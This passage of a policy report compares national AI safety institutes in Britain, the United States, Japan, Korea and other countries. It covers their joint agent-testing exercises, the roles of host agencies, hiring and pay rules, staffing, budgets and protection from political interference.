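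The Singapore and Korean institutes each ran three agents ten times on 11 scenarios, for 330 runs per institute. The best agent did everything correctly and safely in 39% of its runs in Singapore's test and 8% in Korea's. The second-best did so in 14% and 3%, and the weakest in 2% and 0%. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) attributes the gap to differences between the two set-ups. The agents ranked in the same order in both tests, so such a test may be better at showing which agent is safest than how safe it is.

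*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes set up private copies of services such as GitLab, filled them with relevant and irrelevant data, and connected the agents to a real Slack workspace. Another language model played the user. In Korea's version, the agent had to choose to contact this simulated user, while Singapore's software made the two take turns. This difference could change how often an agent asks before it acts.

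The test is also evidence that Korea's institute has progressed quickly. By February 2025 its staff had translated prompts and judged answers, and within a year they had built a test environment and run agents in it. The test is the best public evidence of the institute's technical capacity, because it has published few other scores.

The gap between 39% and 8% also shows why the network has begun to consider what evaluators should report. Its February 2026 statement, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, raised questions that several members later took up. Canada's institute argued in July that evaluators should state their purpose and methods clearly so that others can compare results, while keeping dangerous details secret. The network's guide from the same month covers the settings and scoring rules that caused trouble in the pilot.

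### Which institutes did which jobs

The table is based on the roles that Adan and colleagues found in the reports. The pilot's report names only its three leaders.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran models | Led; ran all ten languages | Led the fraud and leaks strand; ran models |
| Britain | Ran models | Led the hacking strand; ran models | Led the hacking strand; ran models |
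| United States | Ran models | Commented on the hacking analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not named | Co-led; translated; ran models in Japanese | Translated and judged Japanese |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models in Mandarin | Ran models in the hacking strand |
| France | Not named | Supplied a hacking benchmark; judged French | Added tasks; ran its own variation |
| Korea | Not named | Translated; judged Korean | Ran its own variations; judged Korean |
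| EU AI Office | Not named | Joined discussions | Ran models in the hacking strand |
| Canada | Not named | Translated and judged Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and judged Farsi; analysed hacking logs |
| Kenya | Not named | Judged Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks; judged Kiswahili |

Some of these jobs are better evidence of technical capacity than others. Translating and judging need fluent, careful people, whom computers could not have replaced because the judging models made so many mistakes. But a government could hire such people for a few weeks without having anyone who can test a model. Running an open-weight model takes engineers and suitable machines, though a model the size of Gemma 2 fits on a single powerful GPU. Designing the tasks, tools and scoring rules is the hardest part, because mistakes there affect everyone's results.

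Singapore and Britain are well ahead on this measure, as the only two members that led and ran models in all three exercises. France did more in the third exercise than in the second. Its team tested another model on machines it controlled and rewrote the instructions for the judging model. This work is more direct evidence of France's ability to test current models than LNE's long record with other kinds of AI.

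Canada and Kenya are the only members with no recorded model runs. Canada is a rich country with many AI researchers, so national wealth can't explain its position. The lack of recorded runs fits what is known of its institute, which mostly pays others to do research, but Adan and colleagues caution that Canada may have chosen its role. Kenya helped decide what to test by contributing ten tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, which drew on local knowledge. It had little control over how the testing was done, because Singapore ran the tasks and wrote the guide that Kenya's reviewers followed when they judged the Kiswahili results.

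A country's name in the table does not always mean that a safety institute did the work. For the second exercise, Australia's industry department drew on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)). These exercises can take up much of a small team's time. Each of the two main reports lists seven Korean contributors, as many as Korea's whole evaluation office had in September 2026, though some of them may have worked elsewhere.

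### What Singapore started with

Singapore's institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The government announced the centre in June 2022 as a place to work on privacy protection, safe data sharing and digital identity, according to the country's Economic Development Board. Its S$50 million grant began that October. On 22 May 2024 the government gave the centre a second role as the national AI safety institute (NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024)).

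The centre shares this role with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, IMDA handles policy and foreign partners and works with the centre on the technical side. Singapore therefore has a hosted institute, with a university and an agency as its hosts.

About five months after its designation, the institute was testing Llama alongside the American and British teams. It was based in an existing centre, so it already had premises, a payroll and researchers. The centre also had a programme to train 100 specialists in digital trust, and its work on privacy was a natural starting point for testing whether agents leak data.

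Singapore's software may have mattered as much as its staff. It had Moonshot, an open-source program for testing language models, and used it to run the tests in all ten languages in the second exercise, so partners could supply translated prompts without building their own test systems. IMDA also had AI Verify, an older testing toolkit, so some of the head start came from the government agency rather than the university. Singapore has since run smaller tests with Japan, on translating safety benchmarks, and with Canada, on whether models used as judges are consistent across languages.

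Even with this base, Singapore needed the other teams' help to find out why its first maths score was more than six points too low. The S$50 million also pays for the centre's other research, so it is not the institute's budget. The joint exercises do not show whether Singapore could match Britain's harder tests, such as the one on Zero Energy.

### What this yardstick misses

The network designed the exercises to improve testing methods, not to rank its members. Participation was voluntary, so a missing institute may have been busy or uninterested. The clearest example is the United States, which skipped one exercise even though its staff had run the widest language test in the pilot and written code that other participants used in the exercise it skipped. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other participants.

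All the models in the first two exercises were open-weight, and none of the three exercises depended on seeing a model before its release, so they did not test whether a developer would trust an institute with an unreleased model. None of them tested whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, which some institutes test in secret.

The network's results are also getting old. Japan had no recorded model runs in July 2025, but its staff ran a demanding test of attack code in October 2026. A new exercise might produce quite different results for Japan, Korea and the US centre.

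India and China took no part in the joint tests because they do not belong to the network. Its members ran the Mandarin, Telugu and Hindi tests without a Chinese or Indian institute. The judging models did badly in both Indian languages, so an Indian institute with fluent reviewers could have helped.

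## Whether the choice of host explains the differences in capacity

Britain's institute is the only standalone unit among the eight countries, and it has published the most demanding tests of frontier models. But Britain also spent far more than most of the others, relaxed its hiring rules, and began with a taskforce that was already running, so its record alone doesn't show that institutes do better without a host. Several of the other countries used a host but differed in almost everything else, so comparing them helps to separate these advantages.

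People claim that placing an institute inside an existing agency helps it start sooner, slows its later growth, and pulls it towards the agency's own kind of work. All three could be true, in which case a government would open its institute sooner but have less room to expand it or shape its work later.

### A faster start

A new institute needs staff, premises, a payroll and the legal power to sign contracts before it can test anything. An existing agency has all of these and can lend them, so a hosted institute should open sooner. It should also publish its first test sooner, provided the agency has the people and powers needed for testing.

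Opening times only partly support this argument. Japan opened its institute inside IPA in eight weeks, but Korea took six months inside ETRI, even though ETRI lent the first eight staff. Britain opened its institute in one week without a host, but its taskforce had been hiring since the spring. Opening dates are also a weak measure of capacity, since a government can open an institute with a director and very few staff.

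CFG tried a better measure in 2024 by counting the days after each body announced its senior leaders. The British taskforce published its first progress report after 81 days, by which time it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI laboratories. The American institute hired Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety after 74 days. The EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after more than 104 days. By this measure the American institute, which was inside NIST, kept pace with the British taskforce, but the comparison is rough because CFG compared a report with an appointment.

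The wait for a first published test varied much more. Singapore's centre was testing a model with the Americans and the British about six months after the government gave it the role. CFG cited evaluations by the British institute ten months after its launch, and the American institute published joint results after about a year. Korea's institute published its first result for a named model 13 months after opening. Japan's took almost 32 months to publish tests of its own, and Canada's has not published a substantial one after two years.

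Hosted institutes therefore include both the fastest and one of the slowest. Much of the difference comes from the staff and other resources each host could provide. Singapore's centre had researchers, and its partner agency had testing software. NIST had measurement experts. IPA could provide offices, contracts and security experts, but few people who had tested a large language model. Korea's institute fits this explanation only partly. It opened inside an AI laboratory and began evaluating models two months later, in January 2025, but kept nearly all the results private. A long wait for a published test can mean that an institute was slow to test or reluctant to publish.

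Legal powers seem to have mattered less than staff. NIST can offer a developer strong protection for its trade secrets, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the American institute only in August 2024. They had promised Britain's taskforce access to their models 14 months earlier, when it had no special legal powers.

### Pay scales and hiring rules

The argument that hosts slow an institute's growth assumes that the host's pay and hiring rules apply to the institute's staff, that good evaluators have better and quicker job offers elsewhere, and that nobody can exempt the institute from the rules. The first two assumptions hold almost everywhere, but British experience shows that exemptions are possible.

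Although Britain's institute has no host agency, its staff are civil servants, and the civil service normally has to fill its jobs through fair and open competition. This was a problem for the institute because the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. In 2024 it took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment and can legally exempt some appointments from open competition. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), it piloted "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without a full competition. The commission limited the types of role and required both technical and behavioural interviews. After monitoring the results, it raised the ministry's allowance for these hires.

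The commission has since extended the approach to other organisations. So an organisation does not have to be a standalone unit to get the exemption, and a British institute inside an older agency staffed by civil servants could have asked for it too. The commission was describing its own success and gave no figures for how many people the institute hired this way or how much faster it hired them.

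Pay allowances at Britain's AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, work in a similar way. They raise the salary for a level 5 post in one job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager*, from £55,805 to between £105,000 and £115,000. According to another advertisement, the role it describes is outside the government's standard pay framework for digital specialists. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas.

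Even with these freedoms, recruiting is hard. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars. An allowance of £60,000 can't match that, and probably helps most with people who would accept a large pay cut but not a civil servant's ordinary salary.

The label "standalone" is a poor guide to this kind of freedom, and research on public administration helps explain why. *The Study of Organisational Autonomy* (2004), by Koen Verhoest and colleagues, warned against judging an agency's freedom by its legal form. It distinguished managerial autonomy, which covers money and staff, from policy autonomy, which covers what the agency does. The British institute has a good deal of managerial autonomy but no legal independence. Japan's host, IPA, is a separate public body, yet the institute inside it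 complained about limits on pay.

Japan's institute also complained of several layers of governance, but most of them came from its many partners rather than from IPA. Korea is a clearer test, because the government relaxed the pay rules at ETRI before the institute opened, and the institute still had only six people testing models in September 2026.

### The pull of the host's mission

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that officials give less energy and fewer resources to tasks that fall outside their agency's culture. The argument about AI safety institutes also requires that their hosts' cultures favour standards, industrial research or computing skills over adversarial testing, and that the institutes' heads have too little freedom to resist those cultures.

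Plenty of evidence seems to fit this explanation. Japan's institute spent most of its first two years on guides, standards and working groups with companies. At the opening of Korea's institute, Kim Myung-joo promised reporters that there would be "no obstacles when Korean AI companies go global", The Asia Business Daily reported. The US centre has stopped publishing most of its results but still issues guidance on how to run evaluations, which is traditional NIST work.

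In each case, however, the government overseeing the host had requested or caused this kind of work. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development, and the Cabinet Office has the most say over its direction. The American commerce secretary added trade and competition to the centre's mission in 2025, although its host, NIST, had not changed. White House officials later halted the centre's public reports, which is why much of what remains looks like standards work. Kim told reporters that Korea's institute would evaluate deepfakes because the government had already budgeted for measures against them. The institute's host, ETRI, is a telecommunications laboratory and had no obvious reason to prefer that subject.

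Funding is another possible explanation. Writing a guide costs much less than building a test, so an institute with $2.5 million will probably write guides whatever its host. Japan comes close to a natural experiment. In late 2025 its government raised the institute's funding and told it to evaluate models, but kept IPA as the host. Within a year the institute was publishing tests of attack code. If IPA's culture had been the main obstacle, the change should have been slower.

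An institute without a host can also change direction, as Britain's did. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, reports two shifts in the British institute's mandate within 15 months, both towards national security.

The claim that a host shapes an institute's mission is most convincing for the networks. France's INESIA has no staff of its own who could develop a separate culture, and much of its work on the EU's AI Act resembles what its members already did. But standards work was part of the earliest institutes' job, and a standards agency distorts an institute's purpose only if the government wanted the institute to do something else.

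### Staff, months and money

In March 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute put its staff at about 30, the American centre's at about 60 and the British institute's at about 200. At the end of that month the American and British institutes were about 29 months old, and the Japanese one was 25 and a half. Since its founding, the British institute had therefore grown by an average of about seven people a month, the American by about two and the Japanese by about one.

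| Country | Staff | Months since founding | Average growth per month | Yearly budget | Budget per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 200 | 29 | 6.9 | About $80 million | $400,000 |
| United States | 60 | 29 | 2.1 | $10 million | $167,000 |
| Japan | 30 | 25.5 | 1.2 | Too uneven to compare | Unknown |

On these averages, Britain's institute grew more than three times as fast as the American one and nearly six times as fast as the Japanese one. The British figure is too high because the institute inherited people from the taskforce. Measured from April 2023, when the government set up the taskforce, the British average is 5.7 people a month over 35 months, which is still far above the other two.

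The pace of hiring also changed over time, which the averages don't show. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the American institute at around a dozen staff, and the following month The Asia Business Daily put the British one at about 130. In roughly its first year, Britain's institute therefore added about ten people a month, and the American one added about one. From then until March 2026, Britain's added about four a month and the American one nearly three. These figures come from different sources, which may have counted staff differently. But if they are even roughly right, the American institute grew more than twice as fast in the second period, while NIST was still its host, so NIST's rules can't have set a fixed limit on how fast the institute could grow.

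Comparing staff with budgets further weakens the case against NIST. The American centre has about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News, but nearly a third of the staff, so the hosted institute employs more people per dollar. If it spent $400,000 per head, as Britain does, it could afford only 25 people.

Judging by British pay rates, the American centre can have little money left for computing after paying its staff. Suppose everyone at Britain's AI Security Institute earned £110,000, the middle of the level 5 range. Employer pension contributions, at 28.97% of base salary, would bring the cost per person to about £126,000, or $170,000, before payroll taxes. Two hundred people would cost $34 million, leaving the institute $46 million for computing, contractors and outside research. Its real wage bill is probably lower, because support staff earn less. Sixty people at the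 same cost would use slightly more than the American centre's entire $10 million.

NIST may also cover some of the centre's costs, such as premises and administration, from its own budget. If so, the centre's true cost per head is higher than $167,000.

Japan's institute published round staff numbers for the other countries without explaining how it had counted them. Britain's 200 includes policy, operations and national security staff as well as researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Director*. There is no similar breakdown for the American 60. The figures also omit people from other organisations who help, such as the British cyber agency's staff, and don't show how many skilled people left and had to be replaced.

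### The eight countries compared

The table uses the latest public figures. "Tests" means tests of recent general-purpose models, whether or not the institute published the scores.

| Country | Host | Employer of the testers | Staff | Money | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None; a unit inside a ministry | The ministry | About 200 | About $80 million a year | More than 30 models, some before release |
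| United States | NIST | NIST | About 60 | $10 million a year | Some before release; total unknown |
| Japan | IPA | IPA, plus organisations that lend staff | 31 in April 2026 | Supplements of $2.5 million, then $59 million | Public models, October 2026 |
| Korea | ETRI | ETRI | Total unknown; 6 technical staff in evaluation | About $6 million a year | 42 models, none before release |
| Canada | None; an office inside a ministry | Mostly universities and the NRC | Unknown | About $7 million a year at first | No substantial published test of its own |
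| India | IndiaAI Mission | Partner institutions, under the plan | Unknown | About $0.5 million a year for the mission's safety pillar | None known |
| France | None; four members | The members | Unknown | Unknown | Runs in a joint exercise |
| China | None; at least eight members | The members | None of its own found in 2025 | None of its own found in 2025 | Members' own tests only |

(The British total comes from DSIT, the science ministry, whose annual report for 2025–26 says that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.)

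The clearest divide in the table is between institutes that direct their own evaluators and those that rely mainly on people who answer to someone else, rather than between Britain and the hosted institutes. Britain, the United States, Japan and Korea are in the first group, and all four have a record of their own tests. The institutes in the other four countries have published little or nothing on frontier models in their own names.

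Korea and Canada are the best pair to compare, because their institutes opened in the same month with similar starting budgets. Korea's institute ran 42 evaluations with a small team at ETRI. Canada's gave more than half of its first budget to a grant programme and has not published a substantial test. Korea's tests may have been mostly simple, automated ones, and the Canadian government may never have wanted a testing institute. Still, the comparison suggests that funding a small team inside a host organisation produces more tests than spreading a similar sum across outside researchers.

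Some international comparisons would miss this difference. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges a country's capacity for safety research by six criteria, including a national institution or research programme, dedicated funding, a published method for assessing risk, and participation in joint research or evaluations. These are reasonable signs of activity, but a country could meet all six even if no government employee had tested a frontier model. An index built on them therefore measures research capacity better than state capacity.

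### Explanations that compete with the host

Funding is the most obvious alternative explanation. Britain has the largest steady budget and the strongest record, while India has the smallest known budget and no known tests. A government can also fund an institute through its host, as Japan did in its supplementary budget for fiscal year 2025. But new funding takes time to increase capacity. Japan's institute had about the same number of staff in April 2026 as in March, despite the large supplement.

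An institute seems to need both money and freedom over pay to build a large team. Korea relaxed ETRI's pay rules but gave the institute little to spend, and its testing team stayed very small. Japan supplied the money first and was still debating whether to pay specialists more than civil servants. Britain did both, and only Britain built a large team. With only one country for each combination, this pattern is plausible but unproven. A different host would not have given Korea more money or Japan more freedom over pay, but either government could supply what was missing without moving its institute.

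A head of government can bring both. CFG thought that Rishi Sunak's strong support had let the British institute work unusually fast. Government support continued after Sunak left office and the governing party changed. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026. The sum is about 16 times the American centre's yearly allocation, though the announcement does not specify the period it covers.

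A leader's attention explains little about an institute's capacity unless it changes the budget or the rules, which it can do for a hosted institute. In Japan, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's announcement in 2023 led to an institute that opened quickly but was weak. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's instruction in 2025 came with a large budget, and real tests followed. The White House also took a close interest in the American centre in 2026, but by November this had not brought it more money.

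Nearness to developers is a weaker explanation. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but its centre has published less than the British institute. Members of China's network work in the same cities as several leading developers, and two members build models themselves, yet the network has no testing team. Britain has Google DeepMind in London, but the British institute's most detailed recent tests were of models from OpenAI, an American company.

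Access agreements bear more directly on testing, because an institute can't test an unreleased model without one. But signing one is not enough, since Japan and Korea both have agreements with developers and neither has reported testing a model before release. In May 2024 a committee of British MPs called it a "major concern" that Britain's institute could not get developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. By 2026 the institute was regularly testing models before release, without any change in the law. Its access is still incomplete, because developers do not tell its researchers how they trained the models.

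An institute's host, such as NIST or ETRI, may help or hinder its access to models, but the biggest recent threat to the British institute's access came from another government. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute regained access after 17 days. Its budget, skills and place in government had not prevented the interruption.

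Founding date explains the least about the differences in capacity. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same month, although the taskforce gave Britain's a six-month head start. Japan's institute opened nine months before Korea's but published its first tests ten months after Korea's did. Age may still account for some of the weakness of the French, Indian and Chinese bodies, which all date from early 2025.

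A government could give an institute inside a host any of these advantages except founding date and nearness to developers. This may be harder than in a standalone unit, because the host must agree to every exemption and other staff may resent it, which is a reason to negotiate the exemptions before the institute opens. The evidence does not show that a government must avoid hosts altogether, and it can't show how Britain's institute would have fared inside an agency with the same money and freedom over pay.

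### What a direct line to ministers brings

Britain's AI Security Institute advertises its political connections, offering recruits "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, in its notice *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published a letter to the prime minister. A team leader inside an agency would normally have to go through the agency's head to do that.

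The same short reporting line lets ministers change the institute quickly. Ten days after the government announced the institute's new name in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the responsible parliamentary committee to explain the change.

Being inside an existing agency, NIST, did not protect the American centre, which lost two directors within months and had to stop publishing most of its results. *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), by the political scientist David Lewis, helps to explain why. Lewis found that American agencies lasted longer when Congress had designed them to limit the president's control. NIST itself lacks this legal protection, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. No law guaranteed the centre's existence or its right to publish.

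A good reputation can offer another kind of protection. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter showed that some offices inside ordinary American departments, such as the Forest Service in the Department of Agriculture, won freedom from politicians in the early twentieth century. Their leaders did this by becoming known for expertise and gaining support from many different groups. The American centre had some such support in 2026, from OpenAI and a Republican senator, and in August Congress began asking why its reports had stopped, but they had not resumed by November. However, the offices Carpenter studied took many years to build their reputations, and the centre was less than three years old.

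Britain's institute has wider support at home. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, called its work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs credited voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wanted the government to protect both. They also listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models as one of ten gaps in Britain's rules. Such powers would make the institute less dependent on developers' goodwill, but most of the leading developers are abroad, where a British law would be hard to enforce.

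The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) makes a more radical proposal, for an institute with its own governance, an endowment that the donor could not take back, and offices far from any political capital. It notes that the American government repurposed its AI safety institute in under two years, and that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, a university research centre, in 2024. Such an institute would be well protected, but it would study companies, incentives and institutions, not test particular models. Testing models requires developers to trust the tester with unreleased systems and governments to share secrets about weapons and hacking. An independent institute far from the capital might struggle to get either.

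A government can give its institute some protection without going that far. It can commit money for several years, publish the institute's research priorities, and give the director the right to release findings that ministers dislike. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, recommends safeguards of this kind for the institute that Germany decided to create in June 2026. The German institute draws on experts from the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator, while four cities compete to house it. Wählisch considers the choice of city much less important than the institute's mandate and its relationship with other agencies. In early September the government had still not settled many of these questions, so it had time to agree rules on pay, access and publication with both agencies before the institute's first test.
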